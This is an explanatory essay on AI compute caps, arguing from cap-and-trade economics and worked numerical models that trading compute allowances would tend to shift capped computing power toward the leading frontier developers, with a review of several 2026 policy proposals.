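# How trading compute allowances would shift capped computing power to leading AI developers

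## Pollution allowances, compute caps and the problem with the highest bidder

Cap-and-trade limits something harmful without deciding in advance who must cut back. A government sets a total limit, issues allowances that add up to it, and lets the holders buy and sell them. Each allowance (some sources say "permit") covers one unit of the capped quantity, such as a tonne of a pollutant. A firm that wants to exceed its allotment must buy allowances from a firm willing to stay under its own. In *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*, Hahn and Stavins (2010) reviewed eight such systems, from an early market in lead to the European Union's carbon market.

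Some recent proposals would cap the computing power used for artificial intelligence and let companies trade allowances, as carbon markets do for emissions. Trade moves allowances to whoever will pay most for them. In carbon markets this is the attraction and mostly causes no difficulty, because carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere whoever emits it. But the company willing to pay most for computing power may be the one the cap was meant to hold back.

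### Compute, and why it can be capped

Compute, short for computing power, is the work that chips do when someone trains an AI model, experiments on it or runs it for users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, or in chip-hours, the time that chips spend running. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed fleet into the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100s, because each TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100.

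Compute appeals to regulators mainly because it is physical, so it can't be copied at almost no cost the way data, algorithms and trained models can. Sastry and colleagues add that large-scale AI work is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, and that a handful of firms dominate several steps in making the chips. Commercial chip use is also easy to meter. Christoph points out in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that cloud companies already track their customers' use to the GPU-hour (a GPU is the most common type of AI chip).

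Metering compute is harder, though, when companies have a reason to cheat than when the meter is used only for billing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log all its workloads, and the GPU-hours each one used, in a database open to an auditor. They concede that the basic version would not be reliable if a company had a strong motive to falsify its log, and they estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. It is harder to establish what the chips were doing, which their proposal requires because it limits one kind of use. An auditor would have less to verify under a cap on total compute.

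Here, a compute cap means a legal or treaty limit on the total compute that a group of states or firms may use in a period. Usage in the literature is looser. Miotti (2023) uses the term in the title of a treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" for physical limits on the networking between chips, which would stop a user from joining too many of them into one machine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes ceilings on the size of individual training runs, and its 2025 draft would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to verify AI agreements, notes that regulators could also set a threshold by processing speed, in FLOP per second.

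A cap on the size of individual runs leaves nothing to trade, because one developer's use doesn't reduce what others may use. The cap that Dean and Larsen suggest also leaves nothing to trade. It would limit each company to using 15 percent of its compute for research that makes models more capable, so each company's limit would depend on the size of its own fleet. Trading requires a fixed number of chip-hours per year for everyone combined, divided into allowances.

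Whether trading defeats a compute cap also depends on the cap's purpose. A cap could be meant to save electricity, but the people now asking for limits mostly want to control the pace of AI development. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability come into existence. On that definition, a cap is aimed at the most capable systems, and limiting total compute is a means of influencing when they are built.

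### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time, and the leader is whichever is furthest ahead. In November 2026 the leader on public tests was Anthropic. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps an index of its own, has the same two models on top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

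The order by compute looked different a year earlier. These are the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covering research, training and the running of models for customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
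| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide enough that the first two could easily change places. Anthropic was third. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. All five are American. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories as frontier developers; they have less compute but compete on model quality. About 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

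Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, and the paper puts the total operating stock at between 12 and 16 million, depending on how long chips wait between sale and installation. The rest ran smaller developers' language models, recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models for biology and robotics. Under a cap, the users of that compute would also need allowances, which they could sell.

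Developers already trade compute this way without a cap. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI) for up to $15 billion a year. xAI, then near the bottom of the table, was renting out some 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic, which was catching up with the top.

### How cap-and-trade works

The idea of a market in pollution rights dates from the 1960s. According to Banzhaf's *A History of Pricing Pollution* (2020), the economist Allen Kneese proposed charges on waste released into rivers in 1964. The authority would set a price per unit, and polluters would decide how much to release. Thomas Crocker in 1966 and John Dales in 1968 each proposed that the authority instead set the quantity and let the market set the price.

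Both of them worried about regulators' ignorance. An authority that sets a charge has to guess how polluters will respond, then adjust the charge by trial and error until the river is as clean as the authority wants. Dales thought that a control board could instead issue a set number of rights, each good for one ton of waste, and be fairly sure of the outcome. The board would not need to know what a cleaner process would cost each factory, since the factories knew that themselves and would reveal it by buying or selling rights.

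A polluter's marginal abatement cost is what it costs to cut one more tonne of pollution. It usually rises as the cuts go deeper, because a firm makes the cheapest cuts first. Hahn and Stavins explain that a given total cut costs least when every polluter has the same marginal abatement cost. If two polluters' costs differ, the one with the lower cost could cut a tonne more and the other a tonne less, and together they would save money.

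In a simple example, two plants each emit 30 tonnes. The government wants to cut the total by 20 tonnes, so it issues 40 one-tonne allowances and gives each plant 20. Plant A's marginal cost is 10q dollars, where q is the number of tonnes it has cut. Plant B's is higher, at 30q dollars. Adding up the marginal costs gives total costs of 5q² dollars for A and 15q² dollars for B.

Without trade each plant cuts 10 tonnes. A spends $500 and B spends $1,500, which makes $2,000. But at that point one more tonne would cost A about $100, while B is paying about $300 for its last one, so at any price in between both would like to deal. They go on dealing until their marginal costs meet:

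10 × q(A) = 30 × q(B), with q(A) + q(B) = 20

The solution is a cut of 15 tonnes at A and 5 tonnes at B. Both marginal costs are then $150, and that is the price of an allowance. A spends $1,125 on cutting and B spends $375, for a total of $1,500. B also pays A $750 for five allowances, which leaves A $125 better off than without trade and B $375 better off. The $500 that they save between them is the gains from trade. (In a well-behaved market the plants would end up in the same place however the government had first divided the 40 allowances, which economists call the independence property.)

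Plant B buys allowances because cutting its emissions is expensive. It now emits 25 tonnes instead of 20, but this is not a concern because Plant A emits 15 and the total is still 40.

One-for-one trade is harmless when a tonne of pollution does equal damage from every source, but a tonne from B would do more damage if B stood upwind of a town. The early designers of these markets knew that damage often differs by source. Dales's rights still traded one for one wherever the waste ended up. Crocker, who had seen the problem, wanted separate rights for each affected region, so that a source that did more damage there would need more rights per tonne.

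### The same trade, with compute

The pollution example also works with units of compute in place of tonnes. Two firms would each like to use 30 units, a cap allows 40 in all, and each firm receives 20 allowances. A firm that cuts back forgoes whatever it would have done with the compute. The marginal abatement cost in the pollution example therefore becomes the marginal value of compute, which is what one more unit is worth to its user and so the most that user would pay for an allowance. The firm that loses more by cutting back would gain more from getting some compute back.

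Suppose the buyer is a frontier developer with plant B's costs, and the seller runs recommendation systems for online shops and has plant A's costs. The arithmetic is the same. The developer buys five allowances at $150 each and ends up with 25 units, the other firm keeps 15, and together they are $500 better off. Total compute stays at 40, so the trade would not be a problem if the government had only wanted to save electricity.

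If the cap was meant to slow down the most capable systems, the developer's total matters most. The cap took ten units from the developer, and trade gave back five, leaving it with 25. Christoph, who favours tradable allowances for compute, concedes that "compute is not harm", and the example shows why this matters more for compute than the equivalent point would for carbon. A unit used to rank shoes for a web shop counts as much against the cap as one used to train the strongest model in the world, though the danger they add may be very different.

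The slopes in this example are assumed. If they were swapped, so that the recommendation business lost more by giving up compute, the developer would sell five units and keep 15. Trade would then restrict frontier development more than an even split does.

The $150 price also leaves out the losses of people who would suffer if the trade led to a dangerous system. Those losses are an externality because they fall on people outside the transaction. In principle, these people could buy compute allowances and retire them unused, as Banzhaf notes environmental groups can do with pollution rights. But each buyer would pay the full price of an allowance and share the benefit with everyone else, so few people would probably buy them. Dales admitted that his own scheme had this problem, since people free-ride and the market does not fully reflect what they value.

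### The argument as four claims

The comparison at issue is between a cap with trade and the same cap without it. A developer that buys allowances may still have much less compute than it would in a world with no cap at all, as it does in the example. The case against trade says that it makes a given cap worse, and it rests on a chain of claims:

1. Trade moves allowances toward whoever is willing to pay most for them.
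2. Frontier developers will be willing to pay most.
3. The extra compute they obtain adds to the risk that the cap addresses.
4. That added risk outweighs what the traders gain.

The claim about willingness to pay is close to textbook economics, but Hahn and Stavins list several things that can keep it from holding, including the cost of finding a trading partner and buyers large enough to move the price.

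Whether frontier developers would outbid everyone else is less clear than their spending suggests. The buyer with the most money doesn't necessarily gain the most from the next unit of compute. Anthropic's rental of Colossus shows that one developer wants a great deal of compute, but the users of the other half of the world's compute are paying for theirs too. The outcome depends on how much each would lose if a cap took some of it away.

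How extra compute affects risk depends on the risk in question. Someone who fears the first system to escape human control will not want the leading developer to have more compute, but someone more worried about careless or malicious developers might prefer compute to move from many small firms to a few large ones that inspectors can visit. However, Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the dangers of compute governance in general.

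In the two-firm example, trade is worth $500 to the firms. Allowing it is better than banning the sale of allowances only if moving the five units adds less than $500 of expected harm to everybody else. We cannot tell from the market price whether it does, because the people who would bear the harm did not set that price.

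## Proposals for tradable compute and who they expect to buy

Three proposals from 2026 would let companies trade some kind of compute allowance. In a February article for the World Economic Forum, Christoph wants developers to pay for the right to carry out risky training runs. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, mainly want to save energy and help small companies compete. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, describes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040. In November, Larsen and Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, proposed a limit that companies could not trade.

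| Proposal | What it limits | How companies get allowances | Who may trade | Where its authors expect compute or allowances to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Total compute for high-stakes training runs | Auction | Developers | The "highest-value uses" |
| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for serving customers | Free, by a formula that follows past use | Companies above a size threshold | From efficient companies to inefficient ones |
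| AI Futures Project (Plan A) | Production of new chips and robots | Sale to the highest bidder | Companies, freely | Dozens of companies that catch up with the frontier |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of each company's compute that goes to capabilities research | No allowances | Nobody | Customers and safety research |

### What each proposal limits

Companies bid only for allowances they need, so who bids depends on which activity is capped. In Christoph's scheme, a regulator uses compute thresholds and related signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, then caps their combined compute. A business that ranks shoes for a web shop would need no permit and have none to sell. Trade therefore couldn't move compute from the ordinary economy to the frontier the way it did in the two-firm example, but it could still move compute from the developers in third or fifth place to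 the leader. Runs below the threshold would be exempt, and Christoph admits that developers might split a large job into pieces small enough to stay under it.

Bornstein and Bedi would instead limit the power that companies draw for inference, or running a finished model, to serve customers. They would leave training uncapped because they fear that a cap on all of a developer's compute would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research". A frontier developer that bought their allowances could answer more customers' questions, but it would not need allowances to train a stronger model. The limit might even lead it to train more, since chips it isn't allowed to use for customers are often still good for training.

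If the aim is to slow the frontier, then, this cap fails even without trade. Trade would add an indirect effect, since extra revenue can pay for extra training, and Bornstein and Bedi call inference the major source of revenue for companies such as OpenAI.

Plan A limits how fast countries make new chips and robots. In the scenario, production may grow no more than fourfold a year, and the American cap for 2032 is five billion H100-equivalents. That is more than 300 times the compute operating worldwide at the end of 2025, so the cap still allows growth far beyond today's level. The cap makes permits very important because, if the total quadruples every year, the newest year's chips outnumber all the earlier ones by three to one. A newcomer that won the bidding would soon overtake a company that started with a large fleet but lost.

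Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that Plan A would leave consumer chips alone unless their production looked set to roughly double from its current level. Governments might then extend the plan's cap-and-trade permits to those chips, require a redesign that makes them useless for training AI, or do both.

### How companies get their allowances

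The two-plant example began with a free and even division, which trade then undid. In Christoph's scheme and Plan A, the government sells the permits, so there is no such division to start from. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a passage in which Plan A's permits are "sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded".

An auction gives permits to the highest bidders from the start, whereas permits handed out for free would reach them later through trade. Banning resale after an auction would therefore change little unless circumstances shifted. The objection to trade applies equally to auctions, so a government that took it seriously would need another way to hand out the permits, as well as a rule about reselling them.

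Bornstein and Bedi would give the allowances away. They worry that AI companies would otherwise move abroad to avoid paying, as some polluters do to escape a carbon price. They also reject an even split because it would unfairly give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, the same number of allowances as a small company such as Harvey AI, and OpenAI would have to turn users away.

The proposed formula for a company's free allotment multiplies the company's output by a benchmark and an "assistance factor". Output is the number of operations the company performs, perhaps averaged over two years as in the European carbon market. The benchmark is the amount of power one operation ought to take. Regulators in carbon markets may base the equivalent figure on the cleanest tenth of producers. The assistance factor can be 1 for every company, or a regulator can raise or lower it for a particular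 company.

Suppose the benchmark is one allowance per unit of inference and the factor is 1. A large company ran 1,000 units last year but is inefficient and needs 1.1 allowances for each. It receives 1,000 allowances, which is enough for 909 units. A small company ran 100 units and needs only 0.8 allowances for each, so it receives 100 and has 20 to spare. It could use those 20 to run 25 more units. If it sells them instead, it can still serve its existing customers and earns some cash, and the large company can run about 18 more units.

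The sale gives the small company income and its larger rival compute. It could also affect their future allotments, because free allowances are based on past use. If the small company had grown to 125 units, it would eventually have qualified for about 125 allowances. By selling, it stays at 100, while using the extra compute helps the buyer maintain its future allotment.

Small companies would not necessarily be the efficient ones, either. Power per operation depends heavily on chips and cooling, and large companies can afford the newest of both. Bornstein and Bedi themselves report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold.

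Their example of a company that grew by being efficient is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that matched frontier models at a fraction of the cost. But one of the techniques they credit, mixture of experts, saves compute by using only part of the model for each piece of text. This reduces the number of operations in an answer but doesn't in itself reduce the power each operation takes. Under the formula, DeepSeek's output would fall, and its kind of efficiency would be rewarded only until the two-year average caught up and its free allotment fell too.

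Companies that compute less than a minimum amount would stay outside the scheme, needing no allowances but also receiving none to sell. Bornstein and Bedi hope that academics will profit from the market, which could happen only if the minimum were low enough for the scheme to include university laboratories.

### What the authors expect trade to do

Christoph sees it as an advantage of tradable permits that the market "allocates scarce frontier compute to the highest-value uses". But in an auction, permits go to the bidders willing and able to pay the most. A developer whose training run would greatly benefit the public could still be outbid if it had no way to charge for those benefits.

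The same article says that frontier development "continues to concentrate in a handful of firms" and warns that reform will become much harder if governments wait until it is even more concentrated. Yet it proposes no limit on how many permits one of those firms may buy. It does propose a risk multiplier, under which independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and a developer with weak ones would need more permits for the same amount of compute. This would make weak safeguards expensive, but a developer with strong safeguards would pay less for the same compute even if it were far ahead of everybody else.

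Bornstein and Bedi are more worried about concentration. They call the market for the best models an oligopoly and fear it will give a few companies unchecked power over the rest of society. They also think the companies with the most compute are the most likely to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do).

Their remedy is to let small companies earn money by selling surplus allowances to less efficient companies. The money could keep a start-up in business while it breaks into the industry, or pay for computing equipment. But to serve more customers with new equipment, the start-up will need allowances like those it sold. And if compute determines which company reaches general intelligence first, as they believe, selling allowances helps a small company survive more than it helps it catch up.

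They do mention one tool that a regulator could use against a dominant company. The regulator could penalise "monopolistic actions", among other offences, by lowering the company's assistance factor, which would reduce its free allowances. The company could still buy as many allowances as it could afford.

Of the proposals, Plan A aims most explicitly to spread AI around. It calls for dozens of companies across the world to catch up with the frontier, and for governments to sell compute permits to the highest bidders. These aims seem to conflict, since companies that are behind will often have less money. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-author Daniel Kokotajlo said that two other parts of the plan would let companies catch up. Governments would rule out sudden leaps in capability, and companies would have to publish how they train their models,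 so followers would have the time and knowledge to draw level.

The plan would also stop advances in the most capable AI for a while in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms the top human experts. Companies in several countries would reach that level. Kokotajlo expects AI to be something like a commodity by then, with many equivalent products competing for customers.

This largely reconciles the two aims on capability. While the halt lasts, the highest bidder for permits cannot lawfully use them to build a smarter model than everyone else's, but it can still run more copies of the model it has. Kokotajlo has reason to care about the number of copies, because he objects to "a few giant armies of supergeniuses" under the control of a few chief executives. A company can learn how to build a frontier model from published research, but running millions of copies takes chips, which depend on permits.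 Neither slower progress nor open research limits how many permits one company can buy.

Governments could in principle decide which uses of compute deserve priority. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that the plan contains almost no detail about how governments would permit or prohibit particular uses. If governments do not set priorities, the companies that can afford the permits will decide how the compute is used.

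### Who gets the money

Plan A would pay most of the permit fees to the public. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, each American adult in the scenario would receive a "Citizen's Dividend" of $45,000 in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults outside the United States and China would get an average of $1,200 a year at first, and $10,000 by 2035.

Such sums assume extraordinary economic growth. Rodriguez and Cox put it at about 85 percent by 2032–33, while Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* gives 50 percent for 2032. The brief also notes that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how much automated research would yield and how fast AI would spread. But even a much smaller dividend would give voters a reason to want high permit prices. If a government stopped the richest company from bidding for more permits, the price would probably fall, and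 so would everybody's dividend.

Growiec and fellow economists examined Plan A's permits as a way to reduce inequality. They found that the permits amount to a tax on compute and robots that pays for a basic income. Incomes become more equal, but a narrow group still owns the compute and robots. They contrast this with universal basic capital, which would give everyone a holding that earns a share of capital income and can't be sold or accumulated. In their model, that policy evens out both ownership and income. They do see one advantage in permits over an ordinary tax on capital, which is that permits are harder to evade because companies have to pay before they build anything.

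This supports the worry about concentration less than it may seem to. The model has no bidders, and it assumes that inequality in ownership stays constant unless a policy acts on it directly. The result that permits leave ownership "unchanged" therefore largely follows from that assumption, and the model could not show a permit market making ownership more concentrated.

Growiec and colleagues are also concerned with which people own the compute, whereas a compute cap has to account for which companies control it. The two can differ, since a few investors might own a dozen rival developers, or millions of small shareholders might own a single dominant one. Growiec and colleagues' policy analysis also assumes that humanity has already avoided an AI takeover, which is much of what Plan A is meant to achieve.

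Still, their distinction between the proceeds and the thing sold is useful for the other schemes. Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them, many of which now depend on a few other countries for chips and cloud services. Bornstein and Bedi's small companies would earn income from sales. In both cases, money goes to people who don't end up with the compute. That may be decent compensation for an economic loss, but it does little for people worried about what the buyers will build, except where the money pays for someone to inspect what they build.

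### A limit without trade

The AI Futures Project's proposals have moved toward rules that one country could adopt alone. In August, Lifland and colleagues argued that it may be good to start with American regulation and seek an international deal later. They reasoned that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less to steal. The cap on capabilities research that Larsen and Dean proposed in November fits this approach.

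Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly. It includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, any AI that a company runs internally to help with these, and work that improves both safety and capability. In their illustration, the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent after the change. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 percent. Their proposal would therefore shift compute toward serving customers, which Bornstein and Bedi want to cap.

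Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research needs auditors who can see what the chips are doing, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as Plan A. Kokotajlo's version in the podcast interview is slightly looser, with 20 percent for research and 80 percent for customers.

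Under this kind of rule, a company that doesn't use its full research share cannot pass the rest to a rival. Suppose the leader has 1.5 million chips and a follower has 500,000. If the research share is 15 percent, the leader may use 225,000 chips for capabilities research and the follower 75,000. If they could trade, the leader might buy the follower's whole share and have 300,000, a third more than its own limit.

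The leader could still raise its research limit by getting more chips. If rented chips count as part of the tenant's fleet, Anthropic's rental of some 300,000 H100-equivalents from xAI would have raised its limit by 45,000. This is an awkward way to add research capacity, since a company needs between six and seven extra chips for each one it wants to use for research. A developer with enough paying customers could earn money from the rest, so the companies with the most customers would find it easiest to raise their research limits.

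## How trade moves an evenly divided cap toward one developer

A treaty body worried about concentration might divide a compute cap evenly, giving every developer or country the same number of allowances. But if holders can sell their allowances, the compute may not stay evenly divided.

As in the two-plant example, holders trade until one more unit of compute is worth the same to all of them, however many there are. A buyer does its most valuable work first, so each extra unit goes to something slightly less valuable and the buyer bids less for it. A seller gives up its least valuable work first, so it asks a higher price for each further unit. Eventually no price would benefit both.

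Giving some holders their allowances for free doesn't change who ends up using them. A developer that uses a free allowance gives up the price it could have sold it for, so it weighs what the compute is worth to it against what an allowance costs, just as a buyer does. *The Tradable-Permits Approach to Protecting the Commons* (Tietenberg, 2003) concludes that permits flow to their highest-valued uses from any initial allocation, since the allocation doesn't change what those uses are.

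### Montgomery's theorem

This is the independence property. As Hahn and Stavins state it, trade under a cap leads to a cost-effective outcome that does not depend on who initially received the allowances. Montgomery (1972) proved it in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* for a harder problem than a compute cap poses.

In Montgomery's problem, smoke from each factory drifts to several places, and the authority limits the concentration of pollution at each. A factory needs separate licences for each place its smoke reaches, and the number depends on how much of the smoke gets there. Montgomery proved that trade in these licences meets all the limits at the lowest cost, whatever the initial allocation.

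He also studied simpler licences to emit, for which the result was weaker. Krupnick, Oates and Van De Verg (1983), in *On Marketable Air-Pollution Permits*, traced the weakness to his rule against any trade that made the air worse anywhere, even in places well within their pollution limits. Under that rule, trade could not reach the cheapest outcome from some starting allotments. They found that if the rule instead allowed any trade that kept every place within its limit, the starting allotment again made no difference.

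A compute cap with one-for-one trade has a single limit, and every unit counts equally toward it. For that case, Tietenberg's *The Evolution of Emissions Trading* points to a simpler proof from 1971. Baumol and Oates showed that charging every polluter the same rate achieves a given total cut at the lowest cost. A market in which everyone pays the same price does this too.

The independence property helped make cap-and-trade popular with politicians, because they could hand out allowances to win votes without changing the environmental result. Hahn and Stavins recount that in 1990, extra allowances for Ohio's coal-burning power companies won Senator John Glenn's support for a bill to cut sulphur pollution.

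The same property is a drawback for anyone trying to keep compute spread out. Under the conditions of the theorem, a leading developer given no allowances would end up with as many as if it had received the whole cap. The starting allotment determines only who pays whom, so a regulator can use it to make small laboratories or poor countries richer but not to change where the compute goes.

### When the starting allotment does matter

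Hahn and Stavins list six things that can break the independence property, and they found mixed support for the property in the real markets they examined. One of the six is the cost of trading, such as brokers' fees. The property holds if each extra allowance costs the same to trade, but not if brokers give discounts on large orders. Even then, the discounts would do little to preserve an even split, because the further an allotment is from the cost-effective outcome, the more traders benefit from the discount and the closer they get to that outcome.

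Holders may also not try to minimise their costs. People often overvalue things simply because they own them, and a manager may find it easier to keep allowances than to sell them and reorganise the work. This inertia would help an even split last, but holders would have to turn down very good offers if the leader valued compute several times as highly as they did.

Governments have stronger reasons than companies to keep their allowances. Hahn and Stavins, writing about trade in national carbon quotas, see no reason to assume that countries simply minimise costs. A government with a third of the world's compute allowances might refuse to sell at any price because it wanted its own AI industry. An even split among states is therefore more likely to last than one among companies, unless governments pass their allowances on to companies that are allowed to sell them abroad.

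Regulation can discourage sales too. Some American power companies had to give their customers any gain from selling assets, so they had little reason to sell allowances, and a country could put its AI companies in the same position. The other conditions on the list are uncertainty about future prices where allowances are hard to transfer, allotments that depend on past output (as Bornstein and Bedi's do), and buyers or sellers large enough to move the price.

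The theorem also assumes that buyers can pay. A developer short of cash may not be able to afford allowances that are worth more to it than to anyone else. If it received them for free, it could use them or sell some to raise money, so its allotment can affect whether it survives.

The outcome of a compute market depends heavily on what participants bid with, as a market inside Google shows. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme et al., 2026) describes a system that allocates several hundred thousand AI chips among the company's teams, at prices that adjust about once a minute to match supply and demand. Teams bid with credits instead of money. Administrators issue the credits according to how much each business unit and team contributes to the company, and give more to teams that deserve more compute.

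A team at Google is limited to the credits it receives, so the starting allotment has a large effect on who gets the chips, as Google intends. A frontier developer buying allowances with dollars can bring in money from customers and investors. A regulator could copy Google's system by issuing equal credits and banning their sale. Developers could still choose when to compute and on which chips, but the richest could not buy up everyone else's share.

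### From identical companies to unequal ones

Bornstein and Bedi's proposal includes a small mathematical model in which the independence property is easy to see. They assume that a company using x units of compute has a loss of x^(−k). Loss is a measure of a model's errors, and k is a positive number that sets how quickly compute reduces them. Each unit costs a to run. The company receives enough allowances for F units and can sell y units at a price of b each, or buy if y is negative. It tries to make the following as large as possible:

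−x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F

The solution is

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1)), and y = F − x

The allotment F affects how many allowances the company sells but not how much compute it uses. By Bornstein and Bedi's theorem, OpenAI would respond to an even split by buying the allowances it lacked. It would spend more but serve as many users as before. This undercuts their objection that an even split would force OpenAI to turn users away.

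However, the model can't show compute moving toward a leader, because all its companies have the same k and face the same a and b. They therefore all use the same amount of compute, and OpenAI would use no more than Harvey AI.

The allowance price is also set outside the model, so nothing makes purchases match sales. In one set of plots, Bornstein and Bedi fix it at 0.01. If running costs were also 0.01 and k were 0.05, each company would use about 2.4 units. If each had received ten allowances, all would try to sell the remaining 7.6 or so and none would buy. Compute use falls in their model only because each unit now costs the allowance price b on top of the running cost a. A tax of b per unit would have the same effect, and the number of allowances doesn't limit how much compute companies use.

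Two changes turn this into a model of a real cap. The first is a weight v for how much each developer values lower loss, so that the first term becomes −v·x^(−k). The second is a price that rises or falls until total use equals the cap. A developer then stops adding compute when the benefit of one more unit equals its cost:

k·v·x^(−(k+1)) = a + b

which gives

x = (k·v / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

Since k, a and b are the same for everyone, each developer's compute is proportional to v^(1/(k+1)). With k at 0.05, that is v^0.952, so a developer with ten times the weight uses about nine times the compute.

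### Three developers and 90 units

Suppose that three developers have weights of 10, 3 and 1, that k is 0.05 and that running costs are zero. These weights are not based on measurements. A cap allows 90 units in total, and each developer receives 30.

| Weight | Units before trade | Value of one more unit before trade | Units after trade | Value of one more unit after trade | Net gain from trade |
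|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0.0141 | 63 | 0.0065 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.0042 | 20 | 0.0065 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.0014 | 7 | 0.0065 | 0.085 |

At the start, one more unit is worth ten times as much to the leader as to the smallest developer, so those two have the most to gain from a deal. If the leader buys from whoever asks the lowest price, it buys about 19 units from the smallest developer before anyone else sells. By then the smallest developer's asking price for the next unit has risen to 0.0042, the same as the middle developer's. The leader would still pay 0.0083, so it keeps buying from both. Trading stops at a price of about 0.0065, when the leader has 63 units, or 70 percent of the cap.

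The middle developer sells ten units even though it values compute three times as highly as the smallest developer does. Before trade, its last unit was worth less to it than the final price, so it gains by selling.

All three developers gain from the trade. The smallest gives up more than three-quarters of its compute and gains nearly as much as the leader, because it sells units that were worth little to it at a price several times that value. The developers would therefore undo an even split by agreement, without a hostile takeover or a broken rule.

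Dividing the allowances differently at the start changes what developers pay each other, but not how many allowances each ends up with. If the smallest developer had received all 90, the leader would still end up with 63, but would pay 0.41 for them instead of the 0.21 it pays for 33 under an even division. If the leader had received all 90, it would keep 63 and receive 0.17 for selling the other 27.

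Trade moves more than a third of all the compute under the cap, and the combined gain looks small by comparison. The weighted sum of the three developers' losses falls by 1.6 percent, from 11.81 to 11.62.

But almost any change in compute looks small when measured this way. With k at 0.05, doubling everybody's compute would cut the total by only 3.4 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that when the exponent is small, multiplying compute many times may reduce loss only modestly. To get the same benefit as trade without allowing it, the regulator would have to raise the cap from 90 units to about 125 and divide it evenly. The developers would therefore have good reason to lobby for the right to trade, even though it would hardly change their measured losses.

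### How far the result depends on the numbers

The value of 0.05 comes from research on how a language model's loss falls as training compute increases. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later measurements and reports that nearly all of them are close to this figure if the curve is fitted so that loss can fall to zero.

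Many researchers think instead that loss has a floor that no amount of compute can get below. The part above the floor then falls faster, with an exponent of about 0.15 in the study best known for this approach. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponent should be about one-sixth for current language models in general, because it follows from basic features of how they work. The floor is the same however much compute a developer buys, so it doesn't affect what the developer would pay for another unit, which makes 0.15 at least as reasonable a choice as 0.05.

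| k | Leader's share | Middle developer's share | Smallest developer's share | Fall in total weighted loss from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 22% | 8% | 1.6% |
| 0.15 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 54% | 29% | 17% | 17% |

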